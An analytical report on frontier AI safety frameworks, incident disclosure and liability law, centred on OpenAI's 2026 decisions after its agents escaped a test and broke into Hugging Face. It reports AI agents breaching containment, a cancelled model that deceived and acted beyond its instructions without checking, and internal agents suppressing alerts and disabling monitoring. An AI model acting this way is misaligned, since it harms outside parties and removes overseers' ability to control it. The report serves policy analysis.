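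OpenAI may also have worried about losing staff. Its head of safety systems and several other people in safety roles had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, and that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. Keeping researchers is a commercial reason to pause, but a pause helps keep them only if they care about safety and can tell whether the pause is real.

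### Astra's rating and release

OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later, less than four weeks after its first warning. By the time it formally gave the rating, OpenAI had also decided that the safeguards were good enough for release. It had paused parts of the work in August but never halted it completely, although a reader might expect a complete halt from the framework's rule on Critical models.

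That isn't necessarily a failure, because building the safeguards during August was better than waiting for certainty about the rating, and OpenAI accepted real delays to do it. But the order of events left the strictest rule in its framework with almost nothing to stop. OpenAI was also under commercial pressure. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that OpenAI presented Astra as better than Anthropic's most advanced models.

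OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It warned other customers that the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Customers notice such restrictions and disruptions, and competitors can exploit them.

The safeguards seem to have helped. When OpenAI tested tricks for getting forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. About 85 in every 1,000 such requests would still get past Astra itself, although OpenAI has other filters behind it.

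OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face attack. The test gave models very hard exercises and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. But OpenAI had just trained Astra to respect such limits, and it wrote in August that future incidents might not resemble this one, so the result is weaker evidence of how Astra would behave in a different kind of incident.

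The new monitors rely partly on a model's written reasoning, so OpenAI was paying for more monitoring of a model that was harder to monitor. But the monitors also use the model's actions and internal activity, so they don't fail completely if the reasoning is misleading.

Meanwhile OpenAI was rewriting its framework, saying it wanted to cover training as well as release and to reflect what future models could do and where they would run. It kept the old definition of Critical long enough to apply it to Astra, which counts against the suspicion that it was changing its rules because a model had reached the top threshold. The Hugging Face attack had also shown that rules focused mainly on release could miss a dangerous model that the company never planned to sell.

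### The cancelled model

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model fell short on safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's new head of safety systems, said it had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked it to do without checking with them first.

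The cancellation came at an awkward time, the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference was due to begin. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the model would have been a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. But OpenAI still had new products to sell, having launched GPT-6 Astra that month and two smaller models the week before. It also released GPT-6.2 in November. OpenAI therefore probably lost weeks of sales of a better model, but not its place in the market.

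The cancellation is the hardest of OpenAI's 2026 decisions to explain as a response to embarrassment, because outsiders didn't know how the model had behaved. OpenAI also didn't announce the cancellation as a display of responsibility, and confirmed it only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it.

Even so, fear of blame could have led to the same decision. OpenAI's staff had test results showing that the model was deceptive, state officials had already asked the company to preserve documents, and an investigation of a second serious incident would have found those results. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to cancel the release, because customers don't want an agent that lies about its work. Both motives favoured the choice that was also safe.

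The reasons OpenAI gave don't match any capability threshold in its published framework. They are closer to the requirement it added in August for stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended. If OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 because of that requirement, then its response to the Hugging Face attack changed a decision two months later, after most of the attention had moved on. That would be better evidence of harm reduction than anything OpenAI did in the first weeks after the attack.

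### Models kept inside

Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back.

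Holding back these models would cost a company a lot of money, but that alone wouldn't show whether it cared more about avoiding harm or avoiding blame. The company would also have to restrict what its own staff and systems could do with them. Anthropic acknowledged that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The Hugging Face attack had already shown this, because the model that led it was never for sale.

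OpenAI has disclosed at least one other problem of this kind, which nobody outside the company could easily have known about. It reported that a model designed to work alone for very long periods had behaved in unwanted ways during limited internal use, and that the company's existing tests hadn't caught the behaviour.

### Records that could settle the question

The public record shows when companies announced their decisions, but rarely when they made them. The earlier dates would help show whether a framework changed what a company did or whether the company acted because it had no good excuse left.

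| Decision | Sign that the framework drove it | Sign that pressure drove it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4's protections | Anthropic had paid for them before it knew the test results | It approved them only after lawyers or journalists asked about the February warning |
| OpenAI's two-week pause | Safety staff had proposed a pause in May or June, and the framework gave them a way to get one | Nobody proposed it until OpenAI was preparing its public statement |
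| The warning about Astra | OpenAI had scheduled the tests and set the passing scores before 16 July | It added the tests or changed the scores after the attack became public |
| The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI had written down the required standard before testing | It settled on a standard after seeing the results and discussing how they would look |

Messages and minutes could still mislead, because people who expect an investigation write carefully, but dates are harder to misrepresent. It would be especially useful to know what OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended between late May and 20 July, when the company had warnings but no publicity. If the group asked for tighter controls and the leadership refused, the framework failed the one time it had to work without public pressure. If nobody told the group about the warnings, the framework was never tested, and OpenAI's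 new rules about who must hear of an alert matter more than its new thresholds.

Evidence about releases that someone tried and failed to delay would also help. Companies announce when they slow down for safety, but the public hears about almost none of the failed attempts.

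## Does the law reward safer systems or better records?

A lawsuit may be the most likely way for the public to see records like these, because courts can order a company to hand them over. Employees know this, which can affect what they write down.

### How a negligence claim would run

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that it already applies to American AI developers. But courts have decided few if any cases about general-purpose models. A victim would have to prove four things.

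| Step | What the victim must prove | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | The developer had to take care not to harm people like them | Usually small, since the duty covers everyone the developer foreseeably puts at risk |
| Breach | The developer took less than reasonable care | No court has settled what reasonable care means for these models |
| Cause | The lack of care led to the harm | Victims may never learn that an AI was involved, and a criminal's unforeseeable misuse can end the developer's responsibility |
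| Damage | They suffered a kind of harm the law compensates | Injuries and damaged property count, but interference in an election mostly doesn't |

In one hypothetical case, researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, which escapes from the test environment and damages millions of machines. Two years later, in a real incident, OpenAI's agents left a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. If Hugging Face sued for negligence, it could easily show that OpenAI's agents caused the intrusion, because OpenAI has admitted it. Damage might be harder to prove, because the duty of care mainly protects people and property, and a court might not count copied data or lost staff time as harm to either.

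Frameworks can help a victim show that a harm was foreseeable. A company that has published a threshold for biological weapons can hardly claim that such an attack was unforeseeable. Even so, some courts may refuse to hold developers responsible for what criminals do with their models, as some have refused with gun manufacturers.

Frameworks matter most at the second step. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards and customs as strong evidence of negligence. Because there are few official standards, a victim's lawyer would probably start with what developers have published. The lawyer could argue that the company broke its own framework or did less than its rivals promise.

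This can make companies safer. OpenAI now monitors its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. If most other developers start doing the same, a developer that doesn't will struggle to explain why after an accident. But if every company promises only "appropriate" measures in its framework, a court has hardly any custom to apply.

Industry custom doesn't settle whether an AI developer was careless, though it has usually settled that question for doctors. In a 1932 case, an American appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, although few tugs carried them. A court could likewise decide that every AI developer was being careless, but it would need expert witnesses to explain what more the industry should have done.

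### Why a company might not write things down

Minutes showing that staff found and repaired a weakness help a company prove that it took care. If nobody acted on the weakness, a memo describing it is some of the best evidence a victim could have.

Accidents also tend to expose a company's worst records. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff notice 100 dangers and the company fixes 90 of them, and that an unfixed danger is ten times as likely to cause an accident as a fixed one. Slightly more than half of the accidents will come from the ten unfixed dangers. Suppose also that juries blame the company in 10% of cases where the records show a repair, 80% where they show an ignored warning, and 40% where there are no records. The company would lose 47% of its cases if it kept records and 40% if it did not, even though it fixes nine dangers out of ten. This calculation leaves out the main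 reason for writing warnings down: people are more likely to fix a danger once it is on a list.

The economist W. Kip Viscusi suspected that juries also punish companies for analysing risks at all. In 1999, after passengers were severely burned in a Chevrolet Malibu, a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors (GM) to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. GM had calculated that preventing deaths from such fires was worth a little over $2 a car, and the plaintiffs said moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59. One juror said he felt that people were "just like numbers" to the company.

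Viscusi tested his suspicion in an experiment with 489 adults eligible for jury service, published in 2000 as *Corporate risk analysis*. Each read one version of a case about a fatal car defect. In the main versions, a carmaker had decided against spending $40 million, or $400 a car, on a safer electrical system that would have prevented ten expected deaths. Courts had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation. Participants said whether they would also award punitive damages and, if so, how much. Viscusi tried two more versions on another 206 people and summarised all the results in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (2015).

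| What the company had done before rejecting the safer design | Share who would punish it | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis of costs and benefits | 85% | $1 million |
| An analysis that valued each life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| An analysis that valued each life at $3 million, as the road-safety regulator did | No lower | $10 million |
| An engineer's analysis that the company didn't use | 89% | $3 million |
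| An analysis, with an explanation of how similar ones had made its cars safer | 76% | $1 million |

The safer design cost $4 million for each life saved, so the company's choice was reasonable by the regulator's own method. But the participants punished that company most severely. Viscusi guesses that they treated the $3 million figure as a number to exceed.

In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, Robert MacCoun accepted Viscusi's finding but questioned his explanation, which was that hindsight makes an accident look more predictable than it was. Every participant knew about the deaths, so hindsight alone doesn't explain why some versions led to larger awards. People may simply think it wrong to trade lives for money. MacCoun also warned that experiments like this can reveal a bias but can't measure how large it would be in a real trial, where jurors deliberate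 together. Multinational Monitor (1999) reported that Exxon funded research by Viscusi in 1998 while fighting a $5 billion punitive award, though it isn't clear that the money paid for this experiment.

In every version, the company rejected the safety improvement. The results therefore suggest that studying a danger and leaving it alone is risky, but not that studying and fixing it is. Skipping the analysis didn't protect the company much, since 85% of participants still wanted to punish it.

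Companies may still decide that it's safer not to put such things in writing. GM once sent its staff a memo listing words to avoid in reports, including "defect", "serious", "safety", "deathtrap" and "Titanic". For years, GM officials treated a faulty ignition switch as a matter of customer "convenience". GM has linked at least 13 deaths to the switch. In 2007 it estimated that a recall would cost $100 million. At the US government's later figure of $9.1 million per life, preventing those deaths would have been worth $118 million, so a proper analysis might well have favoured a recall. Viscusi thinks fear of juries helped create this culture but acknowledges that nobody has proved it.

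A company can also keep a warning out of court by involving its lawyers. In the United States, confidential communications between a company and its lawyers are generally privileged if their purpose is legal advice, which means a court can't order the company to reveal them. A company that expects a lawsuit therefore has a reason to let its lawyers run the investigation. Privilege doesn't protect the facts themselves, and a victim's lawyer can still question the engineers, but it can protect the clearest account of what went wrong.

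In its risk reports, Anthropic must explain whether a model's benefits justify the remaining danger, which is close to the analysis that Viscusi's participants disliked. An explicit limit on risk could look even worse. "We accepted a one in a million chance of a thousand deaths" may describe a very cautious policy, but a company wouldn't want to read it to a jury after the deaths. Fear of juries may be another reason frameworks rarely contain numbers, though nobody seems to have tested how jurors react to an AI company's risk report.

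### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million.

| Subject | What the company must do | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Publish one, follow it and review it every year | Its thresholds, its safeguards and how much risk to accept |
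| Transparency report | Publish one with each new frontier model, including a summary of its risk assessments | Which tests to run and what counts as passing |
| Critical incidents | Tell the state within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | How to investigate |
| Whistleblowers | Provide an anonymous channel, and not retaliate against protected staff who report serious dangers | Whether to change anything in response |

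The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Violations include failing to publish or report what the law requires, making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and breaking the company's own framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

SB 53 therefore turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but lets each company choose what to promise. Suppose one developer promises to stop any test within 30 minutes of a serious alert, and another promises to "respond appropriately". If both take two hours, only the first has clearly broken the law. The second could take even longer without much risk of a fine. The month after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic replaced its broad promise to pause with narrower, conditional ones. Anthropic gave other reasons, and the timing doesn't prove that the law caused the change, but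 a legal adviser would probably have welcomed it.

The fine is also small for companies of this size. If a company would lose $50 million in sales by delaying a launch to follow its framework, a $1 million fine won't persuade it to wait. A violation could cost much more if it leads to a private lawsuit, because courts often treat breaking a safety law as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence.

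Supporters of SB 53 see it mainly as a way to collect evidence for later laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on the law's implementation, calls it a "critical first step". Companies know most about their own models, so the law lets them design their own precautions and has the state check what they say. According to the report, California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks should be. That choice matters a great deal because the state can't check a claim that is too vague to be false. One of the report's writers has since moved to Anthropic, another to the California office that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers to OpenAI. All three organisations have a stake in how much detail California requires.

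According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said the Hugging Face attack didn't meet the threshold for mandatory reporting. Under SB 53, a model's escape counts as a critical incident mainly if someone dies or is injured. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, unless it does so during a test designed to bring out that behaviour. Hundreds of agents can therefore break into another company without anyone having to tell the state. Ziosi and colleagues agree that California must make sure it hears enough about serious incidents.

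Even when a developer reports an incident, little evidence may remain to examine. In *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, LaRoche (2026) points out that state laws require developers to report incidents but don't specify what evidence they must keep. A company usually has to preserve its records once it expects a lawsuit. Before then, it might automatically delete its logs after 30 days to save money or to limit what a court could find, and an outsider couldn't tell which.

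*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened SB 53's safety and liability provisions after industry lobbying. Late amendments also narrowed its protection for whistleblowers, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The law now mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer who notices something odd while repairing a server might not be covered.

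### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois have passed laws that, like California's, cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois also requires a yearly audit by an outside body, the first such requirement in the country, and both OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, the Daily Herald reported. An auditor with access to a company's systems can check whether a safeguard in the framework exists. The Nimrod safety case shows why that check matters, but QinetiQ, an outside adviser in that case, approved documents without reading them.

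The European Union has a voluntary code of practice for the most capable models, based on its AI Act. Developers who sign it agree to send the EU's AI regulator their framework and a report on each such model, so the regulator can read details that a company would leave out of a public document. The Act also allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue, or $1.2 billion for a company with revenue of $40 billion. OpenAI notified the EU about the Hugging Face attack, but GovAI notes that the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation.

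### The Illinois liability shield

Illinois legislators also considered SB 3444, a bill that took almost the opposite approach. It would have created a safe harbour for AI disasters, protecting companies from liability if they met stated conditions. OpenAI backed the bill, according to *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026), while Anthropic reportedly opposed it.

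The bill did make a published framework a condition of protection. Under the text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a developer would not be liable for a "critical harm" if it:

- had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly
- had published a "safety and security protocol" and followed it before releasing the model
- had published a transparency report when it released the model.

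The protocol would have been much like today's frameworks, with sections on testing, thresholds, safeguards and security. But the bill required only a "high-level summary" of these, and an "illustrative summary" of what the developer "may" do if a model crossed a threshold. The developer could redact trade secrets, and the bill set no standard for the protocol's quality.

Even these conditions had exceptions. A developer could skip both documents if it didn't expect a new model to differ materially from one it had already evaluated. A developer that had written a suitable protocol would also count as meeting the conditions if it signed up to the EU's code or agreed to let a federal agency test its models. Read literally, this second exception might have excused the developer from following its own protocol.

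The shield covered only harms that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer that was careless but not reckless could still have faced an ordinary negligence claim if its model seriously injured 99 people, but would have been protected if the model seriously injured 100.

In the trillion-dollar example at the start of this report, a 60% chance of liability made halving the danger worth $300 million to the company. If a shield left the company liable only when a court found it reckless, and the chance of that was 5%, halving the danger would be worth only $25 million. The shield would reward the company for publishing documents while removing most of its financial reason to prevent the disaster.

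The best argument for such a shield is weak now that several states require these documents. The argument is that, in exchange for protection, a developer that would otherwise publish nothing might agree to run tests and report the results. The bill was still in committee in April 2026, and Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which opposed it, gave it a slim chance of passing. He said that 90% of people his group polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability (quoted in Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill*, 2026).

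Viscusi proposed a different safe harbour, which would protect a company's safety analysis instead of its product. If the company followed the government's method for weighing costs and lives, a victim's lawyer couldn't use the analysis as evidence against it. The company would lose this protection if its analysis favoured a safety improvement that it didn't make. The rule would encourage companies to look for dangers and act on what they find. It would be hard to apply to AI because regulators have no agreed method for estimating the chance of a catastrophe. It is also one-sided, since the company could still show the jury its analysis whenever that helped its case.

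### Accusations in the autumn of 2026

On 30 September, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces national consumer-protection law, confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. CBS News reported in *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* that the agency had opened the investigation that summer. The investigation does not establish that any company broke the law.

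Two weeks later, the attorneys general of eight states filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI. Most of the claims concern what OpenAI told people about ChatGPT. The states allege that it misled consumers about the chatbot's safety and didn't adequately disclose known risks, including that ChatGPT can reinforce delusions and give dangerous medical advice (Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026)). Some also want to restrict work on self-improving AI unless OpenAI can show that the AI is aligned with human values. OpenAI replied that it had built protections such as parental controls and would keep adding more. According to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states were following an approach that had won $942 million from Meta.

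It makes sense for a state to sue over a company's statements, because a consumer-protection case can often succeed without proof that a particular ChatGPT answer injured a particular person, which is the hardest step of a negligence claim. Florida had tried a broader approach in June, suing on ten counts that included negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, as PPC Land reported in *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Florida's attorney general accused OpenAI of ignoring and suppressing internal safety warnings, and accusations like this make companies nervous about having such warnings in writing.

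California's lawsuit, filed on 16 November, focuses more on what OpenAI did. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. He calls this an unlawful business practice and a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that the whole community shares. He also alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive.

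| Claim | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI has acknowledged it |
| The agents accessed five customer datasets | Hugging Face found this in its own investigation |
| OpenAI ignored warning signs | OpenAI has admitted that it missed warnings, but California has not yet proved that it ignored them |
| The attack was "entirely foreseeable" | An allegation |
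| OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 losses of control but disclosed only 27 to the public | An allegation |
| OpenAI deceived the public about its safety practices | An allegation |

The quoted phrase comes from *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026), and the figures of 80 and 27 come from *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026). OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem every major AI developer has found (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The spokesperson also said that OpenAI has been open about the Hugging Face attack and has strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026).

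If the figures are right, OpenAI kept about two-thirds of these incidents from the public, which would make its August report on the attack weaker evidence of candour than it first appeared. But the two figures may cover different kinds of incident. A loss of control could mean an agent opening a forbidden web page or one stealing passwords, and OpenAI may have published only the cases it considered serious.

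OpenAI's financial risk is hard to estimate. California is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each of two OpenAI organisations, plus any profits from the alleged violations. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalty would be $400,000, but if it counted one violation for each of a million misled Californians, it would be $5 billion. The court could also order OpenAI to change how it develops and tests its models, which would affect safety more directly than a fine.

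### Truer statements or fewer?

A company that fears punishment for a false statement can make the statement true. If it has told the public that it monitors every test, it can start doing so. But it would be much easier to change the statement to "we use monitoring where appropriate", or to delete it.

Laws against deception will therefore tend to make companies say less, and say it more vaguely, unless another law requires them to make statements. SB 53 requires statements but lets companies write their own commitments, so it does more to prevent silence than vagueness. Its exception for reasonable statements made in good faith should help a little, because it protects a company whose honest estimate later proves wrong.

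Rules for selling shares go further, since investors can sue a company for lying or for leaving out an important fact. That may help explain why Anthropic's prospectus became much more specific about the AI research threshold within about two weeks. But this is only one example, and prospectuses are also full of vague warnings that give investors little information.

California's lawsuit could push companies to disclose either less or more about safety problems. Bonta uses some of OpenAI's own publications against it, including an October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He also uses a study OpenAI published the next month, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise, according to Boone. A lawyer at another AI company might conclude that not publishing such research is safer. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of hiding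 more than 50 incidents, so the same lawyer might conclude that publishing only some of the bad news is dangerous.

A company that cares only about the legal cost will disclose an incident if the expected cost of hiding it is higher than the cost of disclosing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that disclosing an incident leads to $10 million in penalties and damages, while hiding it costs $40 million if someone finds out. The company would save money on average by hiding the incident if the chance of discovery is below 25%. Treating disclosed incidents more leniently, so that disclosure led to only $4 million in penalties and damages, would lower that threshold to 10%.

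Subpoenas, audits and protected whistleblowers make problems more likely to be discovered. California subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September, but only after the Hugging Face attack had become public and the state had opened an investigation. When no outsider knows of a problem, its discovery depends mostly on employees, and SB 53's main whistleblower protection excludes many of the people who might notice it first.

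## Which incentives reduce harm itself?

Employees are more likely to reveal a problem if somebody will use the information and won't punish them for it. US anaesthetists, a Michigan hospital system and US airlines all found ways to learn from mistakes that people would normally hide. The effect on safety is harder to establish.

### Lessons from hospitals and airlines

In 1982 an American television documentary warned that anaesthetic accidents would kill 6,000 people a year or leave them with brain damage. Anaesthetists were also paying high malpractice insurance premiums. In 1985, after reviewing insurance claims, doctors at Harvard's teaching hospitals wrote minimum standards for monitoring patients during operations. The American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted similar national standards a year later.

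The society also set up a project to study insurers' closed malpractice claims. The files contained hundreds of disasters of the kind one anaesthetist might see once in a career. In *Role of Monitoring Devices in Prevention of Anesthetic Mishaps* (1989), Tinker and colleagues judged that extra monitoring would have prevented nearly a third of the injuries in about 1,100 claims. Most of the benefit would have come from two devices that soon became standard. A pulse oximeter measures the oxygen in a patient's blood through a clip on the finger, and a capnograph measures carbon dioxide in the breath, which shows whether the breathing tube is in the windpipe.

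Serious accidents became rarer at the Harvard hospitals. Eichhorn (1989) counted ten in 757,000 operations on fairly healthy patients before the new rules and one in 244,000 afterwards. At the old rate there would have been about three, so the drop could easily be luck. A Danish-led trial randomly assigned 20,802 patients to surgery with or without an oximeter (Moller and colleagues, 1993). Staff with the device noticed low oxygen nearly 20 times as often, but their patients had about as many complications as the others. Even a trial of that size was too small to measure an effect on very rare deaths. Cheney and colleagues (2006) found that the share of claims involving death or brain damage had fallen since 1975, and that the decline seemed unrelated to the two devices.

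Anaesthesia almost certainly became safer, though partly because of better drugs and training. The lawsuits gave anaesthetists both a reason to change and data on what to change. An ordinary malpractice case gives other doctors at most a reason to change.

The University of Michigan Health System tried to learn from errors before anyone sued. From 2001, it investigated injuries, told patients what had gone wrong, and offered compensation when poor care had caused the injury. It continued to fight claims over care it considered reasonable. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) compares the periods before and after the programme.

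| Measure, per 100,000 patient visits | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims each month | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits each month | 2.13 | 0.75 |

The hospital system's liability costs also fell by more than half. But malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years of the study, which had no comparison group. The system was unusual in that it employed its own doctors and insured itself, so it kept whatever it saved by preventing injuries.

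Later results elsewhere were less dramatic. Kachalia and colleagues (2018) compared Massachusetts hospitals that adopted a similar programme with others that hadn't. Claims and legal costs improved at some of the hospitals with the programme and worsened at none. After the University of Illinois Hospital in Chicago began a programme like Michigan's, staff reported more incidents, while claims and costs fell. Several states have tried keeping doctors' apologies out of court, but *Defensive Medicine: A Case and Review* found little meaningful data on whether this helps.

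These studies mostly measured claims and costs. They show that a hospital can admit mistakes without going bankrupt, which many lawyers had doubted, but not that fewer patients were injured.

Aviation's reporting system began after a crash that a shared warning could have prevented. In December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction and flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

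The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American flying, set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 it handed the programme to NASA, which removes names from the reports and has no power to punish anyone. A pilot who reports a violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, though the FAA may still record the violation. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents.

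NASA has since received more than two million reports and sent out thousands of warnings about hazards such as confusing charts. American airline crashes became far rarer over the same decades. But the FAA also responded to the 1974 crash by requiring airliners to carry devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground, and engines, simulators and air traffic control all improved. We can't tell from the reports how much the system helped, because voluntary reports may rise when flying gets more dangerous or when people trust the system more.

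In all three cases, people learned about a failure within months and could count something afterwards, even if only claims. They could also report failures without ruining themselves, but none of the arrangements protected reckless conduct. AI developers also have many small failures to learn from, such as agents that leave a test environment. It is less certain that preventing small failures would prevent a catastrophe, since the two may have different causes.

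### Strict liability

Strict liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, however careful it was. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places must pay for any injuries the tiger causes, even after taking precautions. American courts already apply a similar rule to "ultrahazardous" activities such as blasting. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) argues that advanced AI belongs in this category because nobody can fully remove the risk it creates for digital infrastructure.

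In the trillion-dollar example, a company that could pay at most $100 billion had a 1% chance of causing a disaster. Suppose that under strict liability it would always have to pay after a disaster, instead of 60% of the time, or 20% with a good paper record.

| What the company buys | Saving under negligence | Saving under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that halve the chance of harm | $0.3 billion | $0.5 billion |
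| A better paper record | $0.4 billion | Nothing |
| Both | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |

Under strict liability, the company no longer has any reason to favor the record over preventing harm. But its reward for preventing a dollar of expected harm rises from six cents to only ten, because it can't lose more than it is able to pay. Safeguards that cost $1 billion and would save society $5 billion would therefore still lose the company money.

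Even under a strict liability law, a victim must prove that the company's model caused the harm. If an attacker could have used any of ten similar models, the company might escape liability as easily as it would without the law. A developer that wanted to avoid paying could keep few logs, or put its riskiest work in a subsidiary that owned almost nothing. The law would therefore need rules on preserving evidence and on parent companies' liability for their subsidiaries.

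Liability is a particular problem for open models, whose weights anyone can download, because their developers can't monitor users or withdraw a dangerous version. A developer that had to pay for all the harm strangers did with its model might stop releasing the weights. Society would lose useful research and some competition, but attackers would also lose a way to get capable models. The objection to liability is therefore stronger for models that can't do much damage.

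Kahn also raises the possibility that strict liability would push AI companies into their customers' lines of business. A developer that must pay for a customer's mistakes might prefer to do the work itself, so that it can control the risk and keep the profit.

Strict liability might also make companies too cautious. A developer would pay when its model's medical answer hurt someone, but would earn very little of the benefit when one saved a life. IatroBench suggests that models may already withhold useful help from patients, and strict liability could make that worse. Porcaro's argument is more convincing for an agent that breaks into a stranger's computer than for a chatbot answering someone who chose to ask. The stranger never accepted the risk and gains nothing from the agent's work.

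Some recent proposals follow that distinction. The SAFE AI Act, a draft US House bill, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). A bipartisan group of senators wants civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). The plaintiffs in a class action over the Hugging Face attack argue that OpenAI can't defend itself by saying that its agents acted on their own (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). A clear strict liability rule would make that defence irrelevant.

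### Making companies pay for near-catastrophes

In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes punitive damages in smaller cases that could have gone much worse. A court can't collect damages after human extinction, after a disaster that stops the legal system from working, or after one that bankrupts the defendant many times over, so he would have courts collect earlier.

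Suppose a model injures a few people, and the accident reveals that things could have gone far worse: there was a 0.01% risk of a million deaths, and a risk of one in a million that nobody would have survived at all. The first risk amounts to 100 expected deaths and the second to about 8,000, counting only people alive today. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so the expected harm from the two risks is about $81 billion. Weil would spread a sum like that across the cases in which victims can sue and the company can pay.

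In the trillion-dollar example, the company can pay for the first $100 billion of harm. The disaster has a 1% chance of happening, so the other $900 billion amounts to $9 billion of expected harm that the company could not pay for. If there is also a 20% chance of a smaller accident that reveals the danger, a punitive award of $45 billion for that accident would make the company pay the missing $9 billion on average. Safeguards that halved the chances of the accident and the disaster would then save the company about $5 billion on average, the same as they would save society.

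This works only if smaller accidents, which serve as warnings, are much more common than disasters. If the chance of a smaller accident were 2%, the award would have to be $450 billion, which the company couldn't pay. Weil would increase the award when the same precautions prevent both smaller accidents and disasters, since a company that works hard to avoid the first will then also reduce the risk of the second.

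American law doesn't currently allow the punitive damages Weil proposes. Judges require malice or recklessness before a jury can award them, and the Constitution limits how large they can be compared with ordinary damages. Weil also wants courts to treat training and deploying advanced models as abnormally dangerous, so that strict liability applies. A legislature could change some of these rules, but not the constitutional limit.

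Juries would have to estimate the risk of extinction, with experts on each side giving them wildly different figures. Weil replies that the juries' estimates don't have to be accurate. If they are as likely to be too high as too low, a company deciding whether to release a model will still expect to pay roughly the right amount. However, Viscusi's experiment suggests that jurors tend to err against companies that have put a price on risk. If a developer honestly recorded a one in a million chance of extinction, plaintiffs could use that figure as the starting point for their claim.

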